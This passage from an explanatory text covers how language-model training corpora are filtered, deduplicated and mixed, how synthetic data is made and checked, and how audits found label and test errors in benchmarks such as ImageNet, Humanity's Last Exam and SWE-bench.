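The chance that two documents are flagged as a match is about 90% at a similarity of 0.8 but only 9% at 0.6. A slower check then removed false matches, and the team kept the most recent version of each document.

The team searched for near-copies separately within each of 32 parts of the corpus. If it assigned documents to parts at random, two near-copies had only a 1-in-32 chance of being in the same part, so many probably remained. In the last step, the team searched for repeated passages of at least 500 bytes, such as page footers, and removed 14% of the remaining text.

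The team scored the quality of web pages with a simple classifier trained to tell two collections of text apart, without having anyone rate the pages. The "good" collection included instructions with model answers, conversations with ChatGPT, and explanations from a Reddit forum. The other was a sample of ordinary web text that had already passed some filters. A page therefore scores well if it resembles a helpful explanation, whether or not the explanation is true.

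Another classifier, trained on labels from language models, sorted the pages into 24 topics. It matched the reference label on about 76% of a held-out sample. With 20 quality levels for each topic, the team had 480 groups of pages to choose from.

**Mixing.** The final corpus holds 5.93 trillion tokens, of which 76% come from web pages, 14% from academic PDFs and 7% from computer code. The rest comes from mathematical web pages, scientific papers and encyclopaedias. The team repeated text it considered valuable, so the pool's 137 billion tokens of code became 409 billion in the mix. In one example for web text, the team discarded the lowest-scoring 40% and included the top 5% seven times.

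The team also had to filter the PDFs for privacy. A conference paper and a bank statement may both give a person's name and employer, but only the paper is meant for the public. The team worked with annotators to decide which kinds of document were unsuitable. The resulting rules amounted to an annotation guideline, which language models applied to the PDFs, so people didn't have to label 156 million documents. This removed 4.9% of the PDFs.

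### Choosing filters with small models

Teams use experiments to make choices such as requiring five sentences on a page or including seven copies of the best text, because they have no theory for setting these numbers. They could train a full-size model on each version of the data, but the larger Olmo 3 model took about 47 days to pretrain, mostly on 1,024 specialised processors. Teams therefore train small models on each version, score them on the same benchmarks and keep the version whose models do best. Two open corpora from 2024, FineWeb and DCLM, helped make this the usual method.

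To choose their mix, Ettinger and colleagues trained models with 30 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), each on three billion tokens mixed in different proportions. Their rule of thumb was five models for each category of data, so 24 web topics would need 120. They then fitted formulas to predict how other mixes would score and searched for the mix with the best predicted score, while limiting how often any category could repeat. A one-billion-parameter model trained on the chosen web mix did better on average than one trained on the natural proportions, though it did worse on 13 of 54 tasks.

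The team's own web data wasn't ready when the mixing experiments began, so the team used the DCLM corpus instead and expected the results to carry over. The PDFs arrived even later, and the team had to fit them around the proportions it had already chosen.

Small differences between scores can also be due to chance. *DataDecide* (2025) trained 1,050 models on 25 versions of the data, at 14 model sizes and with three random starting points. At one billion parameters, the standard deviation of scores for the same data could be up to two percentage points. With that much variation, a team comparing two filters whose true scores differ by one point would pick the worse one about 36% of the time if it trained one model per filter, and about 27% of the time if it trained three.

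Training settings can also change which dataset looks better. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared DCLM with a version from which more duplicates had been removed. DCLM did better at one learning rate, the setting that controls how much each training step changes the model, but the version with fewer duplicates did better at a slightly higher rate. Researchers usually keep the settings the same for every dataset to make the comparison fair, but each dataset has its own best settings, and the engineers who train the final model will look for them.

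Their remedy is to train the small models at a much lower learning rate than usual. They used these models to rank 23 versions of the data, then compared the ranking with that of one-billion-parameter models whose settings they had tuned separately for each version. The rank correlation was above 0.95, where 1 means the same order. The fix is useful and easy to apply, although commercial models are much larger than the ones they tested.

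### How benchmarks define quality

Even a more reliable comparison identifies the best data only for the tests the team has chosen. When Ettinger and colleagues changed their tests to emphasise question answering, mathematics or programming, the method recommended a different mix of data each time.

They found the same conflict when choosing data for midtraining, a shorter stage after the main pretraining. These are the average scores for three mixes of 100 billion tokens.

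| Midtraining mix | Mathematics | Programming | Multiple choice outside science |
|---|---|---|---|
| More question answering; no maths, code or reasoning data | 27.5 | 11.9 | 78.1 |
| More maths, code and reasoning; no question-answering data | 60.8 | 35.6 | 69.6 |
| Final mix | 57.3 | 31.2 | 77.4 |

The final mix is a sensible compromise for a general chatbot, though a company that only wanted a programming assistant could reasonably choose the middle one. The test results don't show how either mix affects abilities that the tests leave out. If no test covers sheep farming, a filter that removes every page on it will look harmless. C4 had this problem because its filter deleted pages containing obscene words, and the tests used couldn't reveal the loss.

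The Olmo team kept four benchmarks aside until the models were finished, so that it couldn't tune the data to their particular questions. But these benchmarks cover the same broad abilities as the tests used in development, so they wouldn't reveal a gap in the team's idea of what a model should know.

A score can also change for reasons unrelated to what a model has learned. In one experiment, the team included the special markers that separate turns in a chat. The model began to produce these markers in its answers, and its score on a test of school mathematics fell from 49 to zero, mainly because the scoring program could no longer read the answers. The team rightly removed the markers, but a less careful team might have concluded that the conversations themselves were bad data.

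Filtering can inflate a model's benchmark scores by making leaked test questions more common in its training data. *Gaperon* (2025), which introduces a set of English and French language models, hid benchmark questions in a large collection of documents and scored everything with four quality classifiers. DCLM's classifier ranked the questions very high. If a team keeps only the top 5% of documents by this classifier, a question that has leaked onto the web becomes about 20 times as common in the training data. *Gaperon*'s own classifier didn't show a significant effect.

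Dolma 3's classifier was trained on some of the same examples as DCLM's, so it may have the same weakness. Dolma 3's web mix is about 0.55 times the size of the pool but contains up to seven copies of the highest-scoring text. A leaked benchmark question at the top of the ranking could therefore appear about 13 times as often as it would in a random selection of the same size. The team searched for benchmark questions mainly in the later stages of training, because models memorise most strongly near the end. It found complete sets of test questions in some existing datasets. Removing the questions lowered some scores sharply but left others unchanged.

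Quality classifiers may also work for a different reason than their designers intended. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) reports that they improve benchmark scores by removing the pages most like the "bad" examples, rather than by making the training data more like the "good" ones. In some cases, a model trained on the filtered pages beat one trained directly on the good examples. A high classifier score therefore means that a page is unlikely to be junk, but not necessarily that it is well written or accurate.

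### The case for not filtering

Mohri and colleagues question whether filtering is necessary. They took a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and applied five standard filters separately. Some were single rules, and the strictest was the full DCLM recipe, which kept 2.1% of the text. They trained models of several sizes on each version, repeating the text many times, and measured how well the models predicted three collections of cleaner or synthetic text.

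The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did better with four of the five filters than with no filtering, and this seemed likely to remain true. But models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did best when trained on the unfiltered text. Adding documents with their words in random order also helped large models after enough training. Related words such as "France" and "Paris" still appear near each other in a shuffled sentence, and a large enough model can apparently learn from this without getting worse at normal word order.

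The result suggests that low-quality pages are not harmful in themselves. A filter helps when a team has only enough computing power to train on part of the web, because the discarded pages would have taken the place of better ones, but when computing power is plentiful and text is scarce, it throws away information.

Mohri and colleagues predict that training on all 240 trillion tokens of their Common Crawl collection could beat training on data from a standard filter at about 10³⁰ calculations. Developers are still far from that scale. The larger Olmo 3 model took about 10²⁴ calculations, a millionth as many, by the usual estimate of six per parameter per token. The prediction also extrapolates from samples of at most ten billion tokens. Developers have other reasons to filter, such as keeping private information and test questions out of the corpus.

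### The people behind the recipes

Qian and colleagues interviewed ten practitioners at Google, who described curation as more improvised than the series of measurements that published recipes suggest. Besides reading examples in spreadsheets, most wrote their own code to analyse data. They liked being able to ask any question, but the code was slow to run and hard to maintain. One had to write a new analysis every time the fields in a dataset changed.

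Large training sets often combine smaller ones from different teams. One engineer said the smaller sets get added and "nobody really reviews it because you can't." A model developer assumed the data team had already fixed everything. Wang and colleagues describe the same division of labour across the industry, with one team choosing the data and another training the model.

The practitioners disagreed about why they had no shared tools. People who built tools thought the field was too new and changing too fast. Model developers thought their needs were too specialised, but they gave similar lists when asked what they wanted. Six of the ten wanted a summary of a dataset's main features, and four wanted to check that it met safety limits. Shared tools for these jobs seem feasible, though they wouldn't settle what counts as good data.

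These accounts are compatible with the Olmo recipe. Several of the Google practitioners worked on safety tests or smaller datasets, where training a series of small models may not answer the question. The Olmo team also relied on judgement when experiments were inconclusive. For example, it read many possible matches by hand to set the cut-off for removing test questions. The recipe includes that cut-off, but readers can't tell from it how close the alternatives were.

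In *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, Linåker, Osborne and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 developers from 14 open language-model projects, including volunteer groups, research institutes, startups and large companies. They found that data curation gets less attention and fewer resources than model training. Copyright also limited what text the projects could use and what they could release, so some had to filter their data carefully or publish under two licences.

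Even these projects were reluctant to share cleaned data, because cleaning it had taken so much work and sharing it might give competitors an advantage. More teams therefore use open datasets than contribute to them. A developer at BAAI, a Chinese research institute, said their team used Common Crawl, which needed a lot of processing, and the Pile, an older collection that was already clean. Reusing a clean collection saves months of work, but the new model also reflects choices that its developers didn't make and may not know about. The study didn't cover companies that release nothing, and they probably share even less.

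The Olmo team found that SwallowMath, a set of mathematical pages rewritten by Meta's Llama models, worked well, but its licence had restrictions. So the team produced its own version by giving the same instructions to a different model, Qwen3.

### How teams make synthetic data

Almost none of the text in Olmo 3's main pretraining corpus is deliberately synthetic, but about 58% of the model's midtraining data is. Ettinger and colleagues describe several ways of making this synthetic data.

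- **Rewriting real pages.** For the replacement for SwallowMath, Qwen3 rewrote mathematical web pages. The facts come from the page and the model improves the presentation.
- **Turning text into questions.** GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, turned discussions from academic parts of Reddit into multiple-choice questions. Another model wrote questions about Wikipedia passages under instructions based partly on those that earlier projects had given to annotators.
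- **Varying existing problems.** The team took 7,500 problems from the training part of a mathematics benchmark and generated 100 similar ones from each. It then generated solutions as Python programs, along with conversations explaining them.
- **Generating problems with checkable answers.** A program created problems, two OpenAI models wrote out their reasoning, and another program discarded the wrong answers.

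Each method can fail differently. Rewriting a page may introduce errors. When a question is based on a Reddit comment, its answer may repeat the commenter's confident mistake. Checking answers with a program avoids both problems, but it works only where a program can recognise a correct answer. Even then, the reasoning that led to a correct answer may be faulty.

The team usually tested a synthetic dataset by mixing five billion of its tokens with five billion from the web and continuing to train a partly trained model on them. It compared the result with a model given ten billion web tokens instead. The Reddit questions raised the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, from 55.6 to 58.8. But scores fell from 22.4 to 21.2 on a test of school mathematics and from 16.0 to 14.5 on a programming test. The team kept the dataset because the final mix had other sources for mathematics and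 code.

One team considered 25 sources of mathematical data and kept five. From a large synthetic collection made by the chip company Nvidia, it used only the question-and-answer pairs, because four other kinds of generated text did worse than natural web pages. The quality of synthetic text varies, so a team has to test each batch.

These tests have the same weakness as small-model experiments. The problems generated from the mathematics benchmark raised the score on that benchmark by 13 points. Some of this gain must reflect real skill, because the score on a different mathematics test rose by 14 points. But when a team generates practice questions from a benchmark's own training set, the benchmark becomes a less independent measure of what the model has learned.

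### Checking what a model has written

The Olmo team ran 80 training experiments on mathematical data alone, but most teams don't do this. *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline* reports interviews from 2024 with 19 practitioners and ten experts on responsible AI. The practitioners used synthetic data because it was cheap and quick and avoided some of the legal work that customer data requires. One compared it with hiring security experts to probe a model for weaknesses, who could take 45 minutes per example.

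Most practitioners checked synthetic data by looking through some of it, which can expose obvious faults. One wanted test questions reflecting many social and cultural identities, but found that all the responses were about tacos. The team traced this to a single example about Mexican food that the software kept inserting into its instructions. A subtler fault, such as a slightly stereotyped view of every group, would be much harder to notice.

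Practitioners wanted data that was diverse and looked natural but struggled to define either quality. One practitioner measured diversity by counting how many of 1,000 generated examples were redundant. A thousand differently worded complaints about late parcels would pass this test, although they all describe the same problem. Where no real data existed, teams had nothing to compare the synthetic data with.

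A few teams had doctors or other experts check small samples, or trained a model on some of the data to see whether it helped. Another team treated examples as high quality if the model that generated them was more than 90% confident in them. The practitioner acknowledged that this was circular.

Checking data became a bottleneck because generating it is so much faster. The pool of questions that the Olmo team made from Reddit holds 370 million items. Reading them at 30 seconds each would take about three million hours. Practitioners said their companies prioritized producing more data. One said that "people just don't want to do [the validation] right now" and hoped to deal with quality problems later.

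Checking data with a model removes the bottleneck of checking by hand, but it can hide mistakes. Some practitioners used the same or similar models to create test questions and score the answers. Related models can make the same mistakes, so it is safer to use a program that checks sums or runs code. A person who knows the subject is also safer, but the team can then check only a small sample.

### When synthetic data degrades a model

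In the simplest case of model collapse, each model trains only on text from the one before. Rare material disappears first. Suppose one page in 1,000 mentions a certain disease, and a model reproduces that rate perfectly. If it generates 1,000 pages, there is about a 37% chance that none will mention the disease. If none do, a model trained only on those pages can't learn about the disease, and neither can any later model.

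Small errors also build up. Imagine that a "model" is just an estimate of an average, based on n real measurements with variance σ². It generates n new measurements around its estimate, and the next model estimates the average from those. If each model sees only the newest measurements, the expected squared error after t models is

t × σ²/n.

After 100 models, the error is 100 times as large as it was for the first. Now suppose that every model trains on all the earlier measurements too, including the real ones. New errors then count for less and less, and the expected squared error is

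(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²) × σ²/n.

When developers add synthetic data to the real data instead of replacing it, a model's error never exceeds about 1.64 times the first model's error, however many models follow. The choice between adding and replacing therefore makes a large difference, and including some synthetic text in a corpus doesn't inevitably cause collapse.

The example also shows that synthetic data by itself adds no new information about the true average, so even in the better case, the hundredth model is less accurate than the first. A hundred batches of real measurements would have cut the error to a hundredth.

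Synthetic data can improve a model only if the process that produces it adds information or makes existing information easier to learn. In the Olmo data, a program rejected wrong answers, stronger models supplied reasoning that the smaller model lacked, and rewriting turned untidy pages into clear explanations. The team also kept natural text in the midtraining mix so that the model wouldn't drift too far from its original data. This process is very different from training a model repeatedly on its own unchecked output.

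Some of the practitioners interviewed in 2024 thought that combining real data with good synthetic data would prevent serious damage, while others expected errors to compound over time. The calculation supports the first view as long as developers keep enough real data and know which data is real.

That is harder for text from the web, where AI-written pages usually carry no label. Dolma 3 includes pages collected up to the end of 2024, two years after ChatGPT appeared. Its quality classifier was trained partly on ChatGPT's answers as examples of good text, so it may give high scores to chatbot-written pages, and the mix repeats the highest-scoring pages most often. The team could test this by comparing the scores of pages on the same topics from before and after ChatGPT's release.

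## Audits of errors and missing records in finished datasets

Anyone who can download a finished dataset can audit it by having people judge some of its items again and comparing their answers with the published labels. Checking a random sample gives an unbiased estimate of the error rate. If 500 of the phone company's 10,000 labels are wrong, a random sample of 200 will contain about ten of them, and the auditors will report an error rate of about 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 9%. Even if they correct every mistake in the sample, about 490 will remain in the dataset.

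Auditors find more mistakes per hour if a model picks out suspicious labels for them. Suppose a model flags 800 of a dataset's 10,000 labels and 400 of these turn out to be wrong, whereas a random 800 would have contained about 40 mistakes. The dataset then contains at least 400 mistakes, but the total is unknown because nobody has checked the other 9,200 labels. The most informative audits therefore check the flagged labels and a random sample of the rest.

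An audit's result also depends on what the auditors ask. *MisleadQA* (2026), a test of how language models handle misleading context, includes an audit of 150 of its 959 main items. The researchers fixed the sample before anyone judged it, and both annotators passed 149 of the 150. But the annotators assumed that the facts in the source datasets were correct, so the audit showed that the items followed the intended design without verifying that their answers were true.

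### How confident learning finds suspicious labels

Confident learning is a way to pick out suspicious labels using a model trained on the same dataset, mistakes included. For photographs labelled "scratched" or "clean", it works like this:

1. Divide the photographs into several parts. Train a model on all the parts but one, use it to predict the labels in the remaining part, and repeat until every photograph has a prediction from a model that never trained on it.
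2. Calculate a threshold for each label. The threshold for "clean" is the model's average confidence in "clean" on photographs that annotators labelled "clean".
3. Look for photographs on which the model's confidence in a different label reaches that label's threshold. If the threshold for "clean" is 0.7, a photograph labelled "scratched" that the model rates 0.75 "clean" is a probable mistake.
4. Count the photographs with each combination of given label and probable true label, then scale the counts to the size of the dataset. This gives an estimate of how many labels are wrong.
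5. Rank the photographs by how strongly the model prefers another label to the given one, and send that number from the top of the list to human reviewers.

The thresholds matter because a model may be more confident about some labels than others. If the threshold for "scratched" is 0.9, a photograph labelled "clean" that the model rates 0.75 "scratched" doesn't count as a probable mistake in step 3, because 0.75 is low for a scratch.

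The method assumes that the chance of a particular mistake depends only on the item's true class. That is a reasonable approximation when annotators confuse tigers with cheetahs, but less so when they make mistakes because images are blurred. The method also tends to miss consistent mistakes, such as labelling phones "scratched" when only the protective film is scratched, because the model learns to repeat them.

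### Ten well-known test sets

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) applied confident learning to ten datasets commonly used to compare models. For each item checked, five crowdworkers chose the original label, the model's suggestion, both or neither. The researchers counted an error unless at least three chose the original label alone.

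| Dataset | Contents | Items checked | Confirmed errors | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 100 | 15 | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small images, 10 classes | 275 | 54 | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | Small images, 100 classes | 2,235 | 585 | 5.85% |
| Caltech-256 | Photographs | 2,360 | 458 | 1.54% |
| ImageNet | Photographs, 1,000 classes | 5,440 | 2,916 | 5.83% |
| QuickDraw | Doodles | 2,500 | 1,870 | 10.12% |
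| 20news | Newsgroup posts | 93 | 82 | 1.09% |
| IMDB | Film reviews | 1,310 | 725 | 2.90% |
| Amazon Reviews | Product reviews | 1,000 | 732 | 3.90% |
| AudioSet | Sound clips | 307 | 275 | 1.35% |

The average error rate was at least 3.3%. QuickDraw and Amazon Reviews had too many flagged items to check them all, so the researchers extrapolated from samples. The workers confirmed 51% of the flags on average, but the share varied by dataset, with 15% on MNIST and about 90% on AudioSet. The flags are therefore a poor substitute for human review.

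The 2,916 errors counted in ImageNet include more than wrong labels. Only 1,428 of the images had a clear replacement label. The original and proposed labels both applied to 597 images and neither applied to 293, while the workers reached no majority on the other 598. Some of these problems arose because ImageNet's creators gave each photograph one label, even if it showed several objects, such as a laptop on a desk.

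To find out what the method had missed, experts reviewed 934 ImageNet photographs it had flagged and 1,000 it hadn't. They spent an average of 67 seconds on each, compared with five seconds for the crowdworkers. They found problems in 41.4% of the flagged photographs and 16.0% of the others. Since 89% of ImageNet was unflagged, Northcutt and colleagues revised their estimate of its error rate from 6% to nearly 20%.

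In most of the unflagged photographs with problems, both labels applied. Only 3.2% of the unflagged photographs and 17.7% of the flagged ones had a single clearly better label, or about 5% of ImageNet when weighted by group size. That 5% is the better estimate of how often the label is simply wrong, while 20% is closer to how often it is wrong, incomplete or debatable.

### What corrected labels did to the rankings

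Northcutt and colleagues compared 34 ImageNet models before and after correcting the test labels, and the overall ranking hardly changed. They then scored the models on only the photographs whose labels had been corrected. NASNet-large, a big model, ranked first on these photographs by the original labels but 29th by the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a much smaller model, rose from last to first.

The researchers' explanation is that large models are better at learning annotators' habits, including their mistakes. A large model could then score well on a test with the same mistakes but do worse in use. The researchers simulated tests with more label errors by removing correctly labelled photographs. When the share of photographs with corrected labels rose from 2.9% to about 9% of the test, ResNet-18 beat the larger ResNet-50.

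The way the researchers chose the photographs may explain part of this reversal. They used ResNet-50 to find suspicious labels, and a photograph entered the corrected group when the workers agreed with the suggested alternative. ResNet-50 was therefore likely to do well on this group, and it rose from 20th to second. ResNet-18 has a similar design and may have benefited too. A fairer test of whether small models handle bad labels better would use a random sample of ImageNet, relabelled by people who hadn't seen any model's suggestion.

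### Humanity's Last Exam

Audits of language-model tests have found errors too. For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2025) had people check 100 questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, the multiple-choice test that the Olmo team used. The 5,700 checked questions are known as MMLU-Redux. The researchers estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contained errors, but they found errors in 57% of the virology questions they checked. A model's overall score could therefore be roughly right even if its virology score was a poor measure of its knowledge of virology.

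By then, leading models were scoring above 90% on MMLU, so errors in the test could account for much of what was still marked wrong. The search for a harder test led to Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 questions on subjects from mathematics to classics. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) describe how they made it in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*.

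The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper. Before a question went to human reviewers, several leading models had to fail it. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, which produced about 13,000 questions that the models failed. Reviewers with graduate degrees helped improve these questions, and organisers and reviewers approved the final set.

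FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI for science, audited the biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam using human review and AI analysis. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, it found that published research contradicted about 29% of the answers or showed them to be misleading. The original reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to fully check its accuracy.

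The way the dataset was built makes such a high error rate plausible. As with the "stumpers" that contractors write, the screening kept faulty questions along with hard ones. If 5% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong official answer and the models failed all of them, about 3,500 of the 13,000 surviving questions, or 27%, would have been faulty. The real figure could differ, partly because some attempts were probably revisions of the same question. The reviewers were the main protection against faulty questions, and they had little time. The prizes may also have attracted people who cared more about defeating the models than about checking their answers, but the audit can't show how much each cause contributed.

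*Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) describes a mathematics test whose organisers checked the questions more closely while making it. Contributors had to write out their solutions, which in several cases revealed a mistake in the question. All the contributors could then see one another's questions and solutions, and a language model checked for errors. The original authors also reviewed every question that no model had solved. Those questions are a sensible place to look for errors, though an author may easily repeat the mistake that made the question "unsolvable".

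### Repairing the exam

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 HLE questions. Outside experts judged each question, its answer and its explanation, and several models attempted the question eight times. Staff experts then decided whether to accept it unchanged. For faulty questions that seemed repairable, two teams independently proposed corrections, and a staff expert chose one or combined them.

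The team accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. The revised and uncertain questions make up 73% of HLE, but that figure isn't an error rate. Some revisions corrected only the explanation, which doesn't affect a model's score, and others fixed notation or missing conditions. The uncertain group partly reflects which experts were available, because the team attempted repairs in only five fields: mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science.

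Some of the mistakes were straightforward. One official answer named the wrong part of the brain as the source of a complete paralysis of the nerve that controls most eye movements. A chemistry question used molecular masses that made its equations impossible to satisfy.

The researchers then compared models on the text-only questions, using the original and revised versions.

| Model | Original HLE | HLE-Verified |
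|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% |

Every score rose by about 8 to 12 points, but the models' ranking stayed the same, except that one tie became a small gap. The original HLE scores would therefore have led to the same choice between these models, but they understated how close the models were to expert knowledge.

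GPT-5.2's score rose from 14% to 52% on questions whose wording or answer had been revised. Its overall gain was about a quarter as large, which implies that these questions made up about a quarter of the test. That is close to FutureHouse's 29%, although the two audits counted different things. The models had also looked more overconfident than they were, because a model that is 90% sure of a right answer looks badly calibrated if the official answer is wrong.

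Models helped find errors and propose repairs, so some of the higher scores could come from experts accepting answers that models tend to give. The researchers also work at Alibaba, which makes Qwen. But Qwen3-Max gained no more than its competitors, and the team published the revisions, so anyone can check them.

### OpenAI's reviews of programming tests

In a programming benchmark, the errors can be in the code that checks answers instead of in the answers themselves. SWE-bench, released in 2023, gives a model a description of a real problem from one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model changes the code, and hidden tests check the result. The project's developers wrote these tests to check one particular solution.

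OpenAI knew that this could be unfair. Three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and the company kept 500 for a version of SWE-bench that it announced in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). AI companies then widely used this version to show how well their new models could program.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's tasks that the company's o3 model hadn't consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem they reported. The audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified on 23 February 2026.

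In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One task asked for a program to read Python's type hints, but its tests required a function called "get_annotation". That name wasn't in the description, so solutions that used another name failed. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description. One task described a single problem, but its tests covered three that the developers had fixed together. Both kinds of flaw come from building test tasks out of a project's history, because the developers could discuss details missing from the description, while the model was given only the description.

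The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which it chose because its model often failed them. The 82 flawed tasks it found are 16.4% of the full 500, and an unknown number of the others may also be flawed. Models were scoring up to 80.9% at the time, so bad tests could account for much of the remaining gap to 100%.

Leaked answers raised scores, because the projects are public and models had seen some of the solutions in their training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the model mentioned in its reasoning a setting that the tests required but the task didn't clearly ask for. Since bad tests also lowered scores, nobody could work out a model's real ability by adding a fixed number of points.

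OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited it too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which OpenAI published in July 2026, estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents examined these by running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher then made the final decision on each, which identified 200 as broken. In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task and identified 249 as broken. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation less than five months after making it.

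The best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests that accept incomplete solutions. The engineers chose this as the most common problem for 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents did so for 4.1%.

OpenAI has an interest in the results, because it can blame its models' failures on broken tasks. But it also criticised a test it helped create, and it reported flaws that make models look better than they are. Its estimate of broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro may be too low, because nobody gave the 445 unflagged tasks the same detailed review.

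### When an error rate matters

A dataset with many wrong labels can still train a good model if the mistakes are random. Suppose 90% of one kind of comment and 10% of another are hateful, and annotators give the wrong label 20% of the time. They will label 74% of the first kind hateful and 26% of the second. The difference shrinks from 80 percentage points to 48, so the model needs more examples to learn it, but the first kind is still labeled hateful more often.

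When a test label is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong. Random label errors lower the scores of good models but usually don't change their ranking. The ranking can change, however, if one model has learned the annotators' mistakes.

Wrong labels in a test set can rank a less accurate model above a more accurate one. Suppose 50 of a test's 1,000 items have wrong labels. Model A gives the right answer to 98% of both the correctly and the wrongly labelled items, or 980 in all. It scores only 932, because its answers match the labels on 931 of the correctly labelled items and one of the wrongly labelled ones. Model B gives the right answer to 96% of the correctly labelled items but matches 40 of the 50 wrong labels, so it scores 912 + 40 = 952 with only 922 right answers. This is most likely to happen when the same annotators labelled the training and test data, which is common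 when a team splits one dataset in two.

A team with a limited budget should therefore usually check its test labels first. Northcutt and colleagues recommend this even if it means lower-quality training labels. Programming tasks with automatic checks are an exception, because training reinforces any solution that passes, so a test that accepts incomplete solutions would train the model to write them.

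### Auditors make mistakes too

Auditors also make mistakes, so an audit can overstate the error rate of a dataset whose labels are mostly right. Suppose 200 of 10,000 labels are wrong. Auditors who catch 90% of the wrong labels and mistakenly reject 3% of the right ones will report 180 real errors and 294 false ones. They will estimate an error rate of 4.7% instead of 2%, and most of their corrections will replace a right label with a wrong one.

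Northcutt and colleagues found signs of this problem in their own audit. Their experts initially disagreed on 23% of the photographs and settled these together. The crowdworkers accepted the model's suggested label for 24.7% of the flagged photographs, and the experts for 17.7%. The experts more often thought that neither label was right. The workers saw only two named labels, so they may have picked the better of two bad ones. Their corrections were sometimes wrong even when all five workers agreed.

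Auditors can estimate their own error rate by mixing in items whose labels have already passed a careful check and seeing how many they reject. They can also hide the original label and the model's suggestion until they have given their own answer. OpenAI's engineers similarly judged each task before looking at the automatic analysis.

An auditor's finding of an error is most convincing when others can check the reason for it. A chemistry question that contradicts itself is flawed no matter how many experts approved it, and so is a programming test that looks for a name the instructions never mentioned. With an ambiguous photograph or a hateful joke, the auditor may only be adding another opinion, so the audit should report disagreement instead of an error rate.

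### Papers that leave out the annotators

Audits of documentation check for missing information rather than wrong labels. In *Garbage In, Garbage Out?*, Geiger, Yu and colleagues (2020) examined papers that used machine learning to classify tweets. They collected 494 preprints and 29 other papers. Each week, five students independently read the same papers and recorded whether each one reported who labelled the data, what instructions the labellers received and whether several people labelled the same items. The group then discussed disagreements until it reached consensus. The researchers later sampled papers from across the sciences.

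The researchers took their standards from content analysis, which social scientists use to turn texts into data. It requires written definitions, training for labellers, and at least some items to be labelled independently by more than one person. The papers varied widely in how much of this they reported, and for some questions "no information" was one of the most common answers. The later study found similar gaps across the sciences, so the problem isn't limited to research on tweets.

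Datasets published for others to use seem to do somewhat better. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Castilho and Gurevych, 2024) examined 591 publications that introduced text datasets. It rated quality management as good or excellent in most, but subpar in 30%. It also found common mistakes in using agreement scores and calculating error rates. People who publish a dataset expect others to inspect it, which may explain some of the difference from the tweet papers, where the labels were only a step towards a classifier. But Harvey and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that many papers don't describe their annotation process at all.

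### Datasheets and the people who fill them in

The best-known remedy is the datasheet, which Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues proposed in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018). It is a list of questions for a dataset's creators, modelled on the documents that come with electronic components. The questions cover why they made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected and labelled it, what people should use it for and who will maintain it. A complete datasheet for the phone company's dataset would include the five-millimetre rule and the decision about protective film.

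For *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* (2022), Heger, Marquis and colleagues asked 14 practitioners at a large technology company to answer datasheet questions about their own data. The participants often struggled to work out what someone unfamiliar with the dataset would need to know. They also didn't see how the questions related to responsible AI, although responsible AI is a main reason for having datasheets. They wanted documentation that fitted their existing tools, with as many answers as possible filled in automatically.

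Software can easily record a dataset's size, its file formats and the date of each change, but it can't record why the team chose five millimetres unless someone writes the reason down. Automation could therefore produce datasheets that look complete but leave out the decisions that matter most. Automation would still help if it gave people more time for the questions only they can answer. Evidence from fourteen people at one company isn't enough to show how common these difficulties are. Documentation also earns little credit, according to the interviews on data cascades.

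Documentation is also difficult to score. In *Machine Learning Data Practices through a Data Curation Lens* (2024), Bhardwaj, Gujral and colleagues evaluated 25 machine-learning datasets with a rubric based on data curation, the field concerned with keeping data usable over time. Machine-learning researchers had trouble applying the rubric, partly because the two fields use some of the same words with different meanings. Reviewers could also interpret the criteria differently. A low score might therefore result from gaps in the documentation or from the reviewer's reading of the criteria.

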